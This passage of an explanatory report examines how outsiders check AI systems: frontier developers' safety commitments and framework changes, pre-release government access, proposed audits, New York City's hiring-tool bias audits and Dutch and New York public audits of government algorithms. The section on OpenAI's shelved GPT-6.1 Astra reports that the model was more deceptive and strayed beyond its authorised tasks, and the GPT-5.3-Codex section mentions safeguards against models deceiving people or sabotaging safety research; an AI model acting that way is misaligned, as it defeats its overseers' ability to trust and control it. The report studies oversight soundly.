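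Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights without disclosing how, and there are some good reasons to keep security measures private. A company could also score well by publishing a policy that its staff ignore.

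The researchers blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and nobody set up a way to monitor what companies did or to inform the public. The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership may help, or this could be another selection effect.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

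A complaint about an OpenAI coding model shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a developer has kept even a binding promise. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that at that level the framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without them.

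OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model with high cyber risk can also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

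Anyone can join the argument about wording, because OpenAI published the framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and found no ambiguity. Outsiders will find it much harder to settle whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world in completing tasks autonomously, which is a fair reason for suspicion but not a test of the new model.

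OpenAI may well have been right about what it meant, but a rule works poorly if the company that wrote it clarifies it in the same week that it would have caused a delay. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

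### When developers rewrite the rule

Developers can also change their frameworks openly. OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of protection. The revision narrowed that tier's security requirement to exclude theft by insiders with access to the systems that process model weights. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had also dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance.

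Some of these changes can reasonably be defended. Tests go out of date, and a developer that pauses alone may only let a less careful competitor take the lead. The EU Code requires signatories to keep their frameworks up to date and to log what they changed and why. SB 53 gives large developers 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it.

These duties are useful because they make it easy to see that a rule has changed, but they don't stop a developer from loosening a limit shortly before a model would have crossed it. A compliance review wouldn't prevent this either, because the developer would be following the new version.

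### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

There is some evidence that internal safety tests affect what developers release. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it could add stronger security. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

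Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI didn't release the model and gave a safety reason, but not the test results, how far the model fell short, or whether managers had other reasons to wait, such as high running costs or a better model on the way. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but without comparable results for both models, outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the company had fixed.

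The decision still deserves some weight because shelving a flagship model costs a company money and gives its rivals an opening, so OpenAI was unlikely to do it just for show. It is weaker evidence for published frameworks. Jain referred to company standards, and OpenAI may have stopped the model because its staff thought it was bad, with or without a public document. Someone would need to see the records of the decision to check whether a written rule changed anyone's mind.

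### Government access before release in the United States

The US government can also examine models before release, under an arrangement that began in 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licence.

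That month, the government nevertheless showed it could stop a model. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, covers the launch and federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article concludes that the result works like a licensing system.

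This might be the strongest check on any frontier developer, since officials may see a model before the public does and have shown that they can keep it off the market. But it's hard to judge how good it is. In early November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Without that information, the public doesn't know what officials test, what result would lead them to object, or whether they have ever found something the developer missed.

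Keeping the tests secret makes sense if they involve weapons or hacking methods, but there is less reason to keep the evaluation procedure secret. The EU has published its rules for evaluations and for selecting independent experts, and a similar document seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Proposals for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published by the auditing research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels at which outsiders would check developers' claims. At higher levels, auditors would get more access and could be more confident in their conclusions. Even the two lowest levels would change what outsiders could find out about the developer in the hacking example.

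| | Level 1: limited assurance | Level 2: moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Usually a few weeks | At least several months |
| Access to the model | Several versions and settings, through the interface that software developers use | Partial access to the model's internals, and the ability to remove safeguards |
| Access to the company | A limited amount of non-public information about the system and related decisions | Internal safety documents, decision records, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, staff interviews |
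| What auditors could establish in the example | That the model solves 57 tasks with better tools | Also whether staff knew this, and whether they followed the framework when they approved the release |

An auditor at the first level could catch a poor test, but would struggle to find a good test that the developer had run and left out of its report. To find one, the auditor would need logs and records of computing use, which show what staff ran and when. Interviews could also help, particularly if an engineer had argued for extra safeguards and been overruled. Even with all this material, the auditor would face the technical limits of behavioural tests.

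The EU Code's external evaluation falls between these levels. Its suggested minimum of 20 business days is similar to the first level, but evaluators can get versions of the model without safeguards and some view of its internal workings, as at the second. The evaluators test the model and don't audit the company's decisions. Under the Code, signatories can bring in outside auditors for that "as appropriate".

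A compliance reviewer would deal more directly with the company, collecting evidence to assess whether it had done what its published framework promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that by May 2025 Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, a reviewer could have read the internal discussions about the ambiguous clause to learn how staff had interpreted it before the model was ready.

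Cost is the most common objection. OpenAI says its new security standards for training and testing have already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and an audit lasting months would add to both. Cost is a serious concern for small developers, but less so for companies above SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Even a $5 million audit would cost them at most 1% of a year's revenue. Delay may worry these larger companies more, since a rival could release a similar model before the audit ends.

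Developers also have good reasons to keep secrets. Someone who can examine a model's internals may be able to help a thief copy it, and a detailed report on a hacking test could serve as instructions for attackers. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, and by giving the full findings only to a regulator. The public would then have to trust a short statement, much as customers relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have to trust a confidential audit report. The statement would be easier to judge if it gave the auditor's level of access and listed what the auditor wasn't allowed to see.

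The shortage of auditors may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. Auditors need to understand both frontier models and a field such as virology or cybersecurity, and developers compete to hire people who do. The EU Code evidently allows for a shortage, since developers may proceed if they can't find an evaluator. If governments made second-level audits compulsory now, companies would probably face long queues or inexperienced auditors. Starting with the few developers whose models pose the greatest risks would keep the number of audits small while more people learn to do them.

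## New York City's hiring law: a compulsory independent bias audit

New York City has required outside audits of some hiring software since 5 July 2023, while outside audits of frontier models are still mostly a proposal. Under Local Law 144, an employer or employment agency may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer or agency must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

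The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, set out most of the detail in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

### Which tools the law covers, and who decides

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Software that only translates a CV or transcribes an interview isn't covered. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rule, it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

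Coverage therefore depends on how an employer uses a tool as well as the tool itself. Suppose two employers buy the same CV scorer. The first interviews everyone who scores above 70. The second gives the score a weight of 30%, with 35% each for years of experience and a recruiter's opinion. The first employer needs an audit and the second doesn't, even though the score could decide many of the second employer's close cases. *New NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection FAQ*, a summary of the city's guidance by the law firm Fox Rothschild, adds that the law also doesn't cover scanning a bank of CVs to find people to invite to apply.

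Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. The EU AI Act also lets companies decide that they are exempt, but unlike New York's law, it requires them to write down their reasons and register the system.

The law places its duties on employers, although most of them lease their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues explain that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over developers based elsewhere.

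### What the auditor has to calculate

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The company can still pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for each racial or ethnic group, and for each combination of the two. DCWP's rule includes a worked example of a CV screener, from which these rows come:

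| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

An auditor who compared only men with women would have found almost no difference. The combined categories are one of the law's better features because they reveal gaps that the simpler comparison hides.

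If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of all applicants. This is a poor guide for employers who interview far fewer than half of their applicants. For example, suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and they are 14 men and 6 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the rule only requires the auditor to report 0.92.

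The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of how the tool assessed real candidates. An employer can rely on other employers' records if it has never used the tool or if it also gives the auditor its own data. The auditor can use test data, such as made-up applications, only when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit.

### Publication without a pass mark

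The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must also post the number of people left out because their sex or race was unknown, and the date it started using the tool. It must give candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days' notice of the tool. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

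The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. In another of DCWP's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The rule would not stop that employer from publishing the figure and continuing to use the tool.

Employers that skip the audit, the publication or the notice face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). They add that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the real cost is unclear.

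### The four-fifths rule and its limits

Readers of these audits usually compare the reported ratios with 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection, and federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

The rule doesn't account for the number of applicants, so in a small group one selection can change the result. In DCWP's first example, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gave them an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. In large groups, a tool can pass despite a gap that chance would rarely produce. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82, which passes, but chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 140 people in groups of this size.

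The rule also does not settle whether an employer broke the law. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the question under civil rights law is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. A typing test for typists might produce a ratio of 0.75 and still be defensible, while a tool that rejects good candidates for no reason could have a ratio of 1.00. Burrows, who once chaired the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, also writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against disparate impact. A published ratio of 0.70 may therefore worry employers less than it would have when the city passed its law in 2021, though they could still face private lawsuits.

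### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

Wright and colleagues ran the first large search for these audits in the months after the law came into force. They had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

The students found no published audit for 95% of employers, but nobody can know from this how many broke the law. An employer might not use an automated hiring tool at all. It might use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or have never heard of the law. It might have completed an audit and kept it private on legal advice, or posted it where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a state in which the public can't tell whether a missing audit means a violation.

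Outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate because they don't know how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 published audit reports would put the rate at 45% if 40 employers used one, and at 6% if 300 did.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* covers a count of 267 employers, possibly from an earlier stage of the same project. It quotes the researchers, who suspect that lawyers may consider breaking the audit law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination suit. If so, the published audits overrepresent good results. Nearly all the audits Wright and colleagues collected reported impact ratios above 0.80, which could reflect either selective publication or fair tools.

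### What 116 audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), six researchers spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of job. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The results were less favourable than in the earlier study. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. The two studies are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to count it towards the 53%.

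About three-quarters of the reports used historical data, which is a point in the law's favour, but employers can pool this data. Readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report, or whether any did. Employers also set different cut-off scores, so a ratio calculated across many of them may describe none of them well. Gerchick and colleagues found signs that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington for tools from the vendor HireVue included results from the same underlying analyses. The rule allows employers to share an audit, but an applicant to JetBlue could easily mistake a shared result for a measurement of JetBlue's own hiring.

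Another 16% of the reports used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify what type of data 9% used. Some of the test data was close to worthless. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will tend to make any tool look fair. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Auditors also made basic mistakes. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 under the city's definition, because the denominator is always the rate for the most-selected group, but 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Employers left out required details too, and the researchers couldn't find the date of first use for 86% of the audits.

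### How missing data can hide a low ratio

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. In several, it was missing for a large majority of applicants. The auditor must report how many people this affects, but leaves them out of the ratios.

A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an employer knows the sex of 200 applicants. The tool selected 50 of the 100 men and 42 of the 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. Another 40 applicants did not state their sex. The tool selected 14 of the 20 men and 4 of the 20 women in this group.

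| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known applicants only | 50 of 100 (50%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.84 |
| All applicants | 64 of 120 (53.3%) | 46 of 120 (38.3%) | 0.72 |

The employer publishes an impact ratio of 0.84 and notes that the sex of 40 people was unknown. Both disclosures are correct, but the tool's ratio falls below the four-fifths threshold when those 40 people are counted.

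Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report the selection rate of applicants with missing data. That would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't help here, because the tool selected 18 of the 40, or 45%, almost the same rate as the 46% for everyone else. If the 14 had been women and the 4 had been men, the published audit would look identical, but women would have had the higher selection rate.

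What an auditor can do is calculate how far the ratio could move. Gerchick and colleagues assume in turn that everyone with missing data belongs to one group, and that the tool selected either none or all of them. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* applicants have missing data, then

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

For the women in the example, this gives a rate between 42/140 = 30% and 82/140 = 58.6%. Dividing by the men's known rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.60 and 1.17.

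When the researchers applied this method to the audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. They accept that the method's assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the people with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. These results mean that many of the reassuring ratios in the audits are much less certain than they look, but neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

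### The State Comptroller's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise the review's methods and findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which performs the bias audits the law requires and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

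DCWP reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. One company could account for several of these, and nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations. But a few borderline judgements can't explain so large a difference. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it decided whether companies had violated the law.

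Both reviews looked only at companies that had published something. Employers that posted nothing are the harder problem, and DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find them. It received two complaints about these tools during the whole period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

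DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first claim is weak, since an agency that seldom looks and rarely receives complaints wouldn't see much evidence either way. The point about resources is fairer, because the commissioner at the time had already told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

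The agency fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to fix its complaint handling, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the technology office, and use interviews and tool demonstrations in its investigations. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some of them. These refusals matter because better complaint handling does little to uncover violations that nobody complains about.

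### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become more aggressive since then under Sam Levine, who became commissioner after Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office in January 2026. The law firm Gibson Dunn's April review, *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), describes lawsuits and settlements over delivery workers' pay and illegal fees for job seekers. None of the cases it lists involves Local Law 144.

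This could change. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) noted that the agency had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. With its own analysts, the agency might have found more than one problem among the 32 companies.

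The law's requirements appear unchanged. In July 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, still showed the 2023 rule as the adopted version. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirement. A council bill from May would create a city AI office with its own online complaint portal, which could let applicants complain without calling the 311 hotline.

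Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes a Connecticut law that borrows from Local Law 144 but will require notices instead of bias audits when it takes effect in October 2027. Illinois has prohibited the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, but it does not require an audit that would reveal such an effect. New York requires employers to measure disparities but does not limit them, so the two rules would probably work better together.

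### Did employers change their tools?

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid automated hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Others may have kept the software but given its scores less weight, in which case the law would no longer apply to them and no one outside the company would notice.

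Giving up the software is hard for a large employer. In a comment on the draft rule, the hospital group NYU Langone wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and needed data analytics to process them. It is unclear whether applicants benefit when an employer stops using the software, because human recruiters can be biased too and the city doesn't require anyone to audit them.

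Repeated audits could show whether tools became fairer, but so far they haven't. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using the tool, ignored the deadline or posted the new report somewhere else. Some 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Without version numbers, the researchers couldn't tell whether a change in a ratio came from a better tool or a different set of applicants. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

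### What the audit measures and what it leaves out

Despite these faults, a bias audit based on historical data is better evidence about an AI system than most of what the other schemes produce. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for testing bias, and a provider following Annex VI of the EU AI Act reviews its own technical documentation. In New York, an outside auditor must count how many real applicants from each group advanced, and the public can read the results.

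The auditor still depends on the company for the data. The law gives auditors no right of access to the tool, and Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews describing auditors' struggles to get the records they needed. If a vendor supplied only selected records, an auditor could calculate every ratio correctly and still publish a misleading result.

Auditors don't have to examine age, disability or pregnancy either. Wright and colleagues mention that the first US case of algorithmic hiring bias, which the employer settled in 2023, involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 could have given the same software a ratio of 1.00 for every group it measured. The audit also doesn't cover whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, or what happens to candidates after the tool is used.

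### The hiring tool in New York

Suppose a New York employer starts using the CV-screening tool in January. It interviews the candidates the tool selects, so the law clearly applies. Because the employer has never used the tool before, its auditor may use test data, and the test gives a ratio of 0.90. The employer posts this ratio on its website.

In March the vendor's update lowers the ratio to 0.70. The rule doesn't require a new audit after an update, so the employer can keep showing 0.90 to applicants until the following January. By then it has a year of its own records, and the auditor can no longer rely on test data. If the same number of people applied each month, the tool selected 50% of the men throughout, but 45% of the women for two months and 35% for the other ten. That comes to 36.7% of the women over the year:

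0.367 / 0.50 ≈ 0.73

The auditor would therefore detect most of the drop, about ten months after it began. Pooling records from several employers could hide the drop again. If the pool included four other employers of the same size that had kept the old version of the tool, the ratio would be 0.87.

An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.73 has met its obligations under Local Law 144 and can keep using the tool. DCWP cannot stop it under this law, and any discrimination case would go to the city's Commission on Human Rights or the courts. But a woman rejected by the tool could find the figure on the employer's website and take it to a lawyer without first persuading a regulator or certifier to investigate.

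## Government algorithms examined by public auditors

New York's bias auditors take a fee from the company they check and work with whatever data it gives them. Public audit offices are in a stronger position because the bodies they examine neither pay nor choose them and must give them access. The Netherlands Court of Audit, in *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024), describes itself as an independent High Council of State with "unique and special powers to audit". The New York State Comptroller plays a similar role, and his staff found 17 potential violations of the hiring law where the city found one.

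Both offices have also examined how government agencies manage their own algorithms. They publish their findings and recommend changes, but the agencies mostly decide whether to make them.

### The Dutch framework

The Dutch government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit wrote one. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) introduced this framework, which anyone can download. The framework's questions fall under four themes, and ethical principles such as fairness apply across all four.

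| Theme | Examples of what the auditors ask |
|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Does the algorithm have a defined purpose? Does the agency monitor it periodically? |
| Model and data | Does the agency guard against bias? Does it monitor the outputs? |
| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the risks to personal data? Does it collect only what it needs? |
| IT management | Who can change the algorithm? Do staff lose access when they leave? |

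*Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), explains how the auditors reach a verdict. The audited agency describes how it limits each risk and supplies supporting documents. At least two auditors grade each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the agency can respond with more evidence. If a safeguard is ineffective, the auditors rate the remaining risk as high, unless the context or another safeguard reduces it. An algorithm fails if the remaining risk is high on any of the framework's main elements.

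### Three passes and six failures

The Court applied the framework to nine algorithms in 2022. It counts any set of instructions a computer follows as an algorithm, so most of the nine were simple decision trees, searches or data-matching systems.

| What the algorithm does | Verdict | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Pass | |
| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Pass | |
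| Flags welfare payments for municipalities to check | Pass | |
| Assesses housing benefit applications | Fail | IT management |
| Assesses state pension applications | Fail | IT management |
| Assesses businesses' applications for COVID-19 support | Fail | IT management |
| Searches for earlier registrations of migrants | Fail | Several, including unclear agreements with the supplier |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Fail | Several, including no check for bias |
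| Helps judge the quality of passport photos | Fail | Several, including unclear agreements with the supplier |

An algorithm could fail the audit without having treated people unfairly. In three cases the main problem was ordinary IT management. The agencies could not show that only the staff who needed access could see the data or change the algorithm. The Court had reported similar weaknesses in government IT for years. These weaknesses matter because someone who can alter the rules for housing benefit without leaving a trace could cost many people money.

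The nine are also not a representative sample. The Court looked for algorithms that heavily affect people and that it thought agencies were most likely to misuse, and it warns against generalizing the results to the whole government. It left out algorithms that agencies had already stopped using, including the best-known Dutch case, a model that the benefits office used from 2013 to 2020 to choose applications for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory.

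### The passport photo checker

The National Office for Identity Data uses image recognition software to help judge whether photos are good enough for identity documents. It outsourced the software's development and management, but its contract with the supplier had no clear terms about the algorithm. As a result, the office could not check whether the software still did what it was meant to do. It did not know which features of a photo the software considered, and it had not assessed the risks to personal data.

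The Court warned that the software might reject photos of people of some nationalities more often than others, but did not establish whether it did. The auditors also couldn't see which features the software used. Even a public auditor's access was of limited help when the agency had so little information to provide.

The office could have learned a lot without opening the software. Suppose it took 1,000 photos from each of two groups, all of which trained staff considered acceptable, and the software rejected 20 from one group and 60 from the other. The second group would face three times as many wrongful rejections. An impact ratio would make the gap look harmless, because it compares the acceptance rates:

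0.94 / 0.98 ≈ 0.96

The agency would therefore need to choose its measure carefully, but it could run a test like this whenever the supplier changed the software.

### What the agencies did next

Before the report came out, the state secretary for digitalisation asked the responsible departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was safe to keep using the six algorithms during repairs. They said it was, and she accepted their answer. There was a case for keeping the algorithms running, since the Netherlands Court of Audit itself warned in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that switching an algorithm off can also cause harm. But her decision relied on departments vouching for their own systems again, days after an outside auditor had failed them.

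Several agencies disputed the findings. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying and suggested that the responsible minister tell them to deal with the risks. The police objected partly on legal grounds, claiming that the Court should have applied the law on police data instead of general privacy law. Two members of parliament later asked the justice minister about this claim, as recorded in the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)*. The objection might affect the verdict on privacy, but it is a poor answer to the finding that nobody had checked the crime predictions for bias.

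In answers published by the Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the minister also argued that the system's design limits how far it can reinforce any bias in police work. The argument is plausible for burglaries, which victims usually report. It is less convincing for drug dealing, which the police also use the system to prevent, because the number of recorded cases depends heavily on where officers look.

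The Court promised to follow progress on its recommendations, and it has kept examining algorithms. Its 2026 report on the justice ministry, for instance, has a section on another police algorithm, iTrechter (Algemene Rekenkamer). But auditing a different algorithm doesn't show that the police fixed the old one. The agencies replied to the 2022 findings, but only a new assessment of the same six algorithms could show that the faults are gone.

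### 433 AI systems, 22 of them in the public register

In 2024 the Court surveyed 70 government organisations instead of examining individual algorithms. It asked them to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had stopped using, this time counting only systems that learn from data. All of them replied. The figures below come from the full report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024).

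| What the Court counted | Result |
|---|---|
| AI systems reported | 433: 120 in use, 167 on trial, 141 ended and 5 of unknown status |
| Listed in the public Algorithm Register | 22 of 433 (5%) |
| No risk assessment, or the organisation didn't know of one | 155 of the 287 in use or on trial (54%) |
| Organisation didn't know whether the system met expectations | 42 of the 120 in use (35%) |

The Algorithm Register is a government website where agencies describe the algorithms they use. People can learn from a public register that a system exists and whom to ask about it, but the agency decides what to enter. The 5% is a share of all systems, including experiments and systems that agencies had already dropped. If all 22 registered systems were in use, the public could look up 22 of the 120 systems in use, or about 18%. Agencies with unregistered systems weren't necessarily breaking a rule,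 since government policy gave them until the end of 2025 to register systems with a large impact.

The 54% combines 81 systems that had no risk assessment with 74 for which the organisation didn't know whether there was one. Some organisations said a trial was too new to assess, which is reasonable if the trial uses no real people's data. A third of the systems that organisations themselves classed as high-risk also had no assessment, which is harder to excuse. The assessments that did exist ranged from full studies of the effects on human rights to quick scans and business cases.

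The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024, English summary) points to an incentive to class systems as low-risk to avoid the EU AI Act's strict duties. Three organisations classed their fingerprint-matching systems differently, as minimal, limited and high risk. They may have used the systems for different purposes, which can justify different classes, but an outsider can't tell this from the labels.

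The Court did not check these answers for accuracy or completeness. It contacted organisations about blank fields, but it did not read the risk assessments or look for systems missing from the lists. One organisation worried that suppliers were adding AI to ordinary software without its knowledge. The survey also left out military and national security systems. The figure of 433, although published by an independent auditor, therefore counts only the systems that organisations knew about and chose to report.

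### New York City's list of its own tools

New York City also relies on agencies to report their tools. State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli first examined this arrangement in an audit of the police, education and buildings departments and the agency for children's services, covering 2019 to 2022. None of the four had a formal policy for tracking the purpose or results of its AI tools, and only the children's agency kept detailed records, City & State (2023) reported.

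A list like this can also miss tools that contractors use. The buildings department said it used no AI itself, but it let private inspectors use AI to find defects in the facades of tall buildings. According to The Forum, the inspectors did not have to report whether they had used it.

The Comptroller published a follow-up on 27 August 2026. The city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations by April, according to Smart Cities Dive. It still had no requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had made some progress, including a steering committee and early guidance on generative AI. But risk assessments were voluntary or advisory, agencies reported their own tools, and the city had neither a complete inventory nor a formal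 way for the public to raise concerns.

The city's technology office said it was reviewing the recommendations and pointed out that its annual report in March had listed a record number of tools. This may be real progress, but it doesn't answer the criticism. If agencies listed 50 tools last year and 80 this year, 80 would be a record whether the city had 85 tools or 300. To find out how many tools are missing, someone would have to compare the list with other evidence, such as purchasing records, software licences or a search of a few agencies' systems.

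In October 2025, the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation said in its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) that it expected to publish new or updated policy documents "imminently". But City & State found that the office had issued no new guidance for agencies under Mayor Mamdani.

The City Council has ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which could eventually do some of the missing checks. The office is to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a process for complaints. It was due by June 2026. By the time of the Comptroller's follow-up, the city had budgeted for six positions but announced little else. In 2025 the Comptroller also found central oversight of AI at state agencies "inadequate", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

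### What the auditors examined

These offices are independent, but only the Dutch audit of 2022 examined individual algorithms in any depth.

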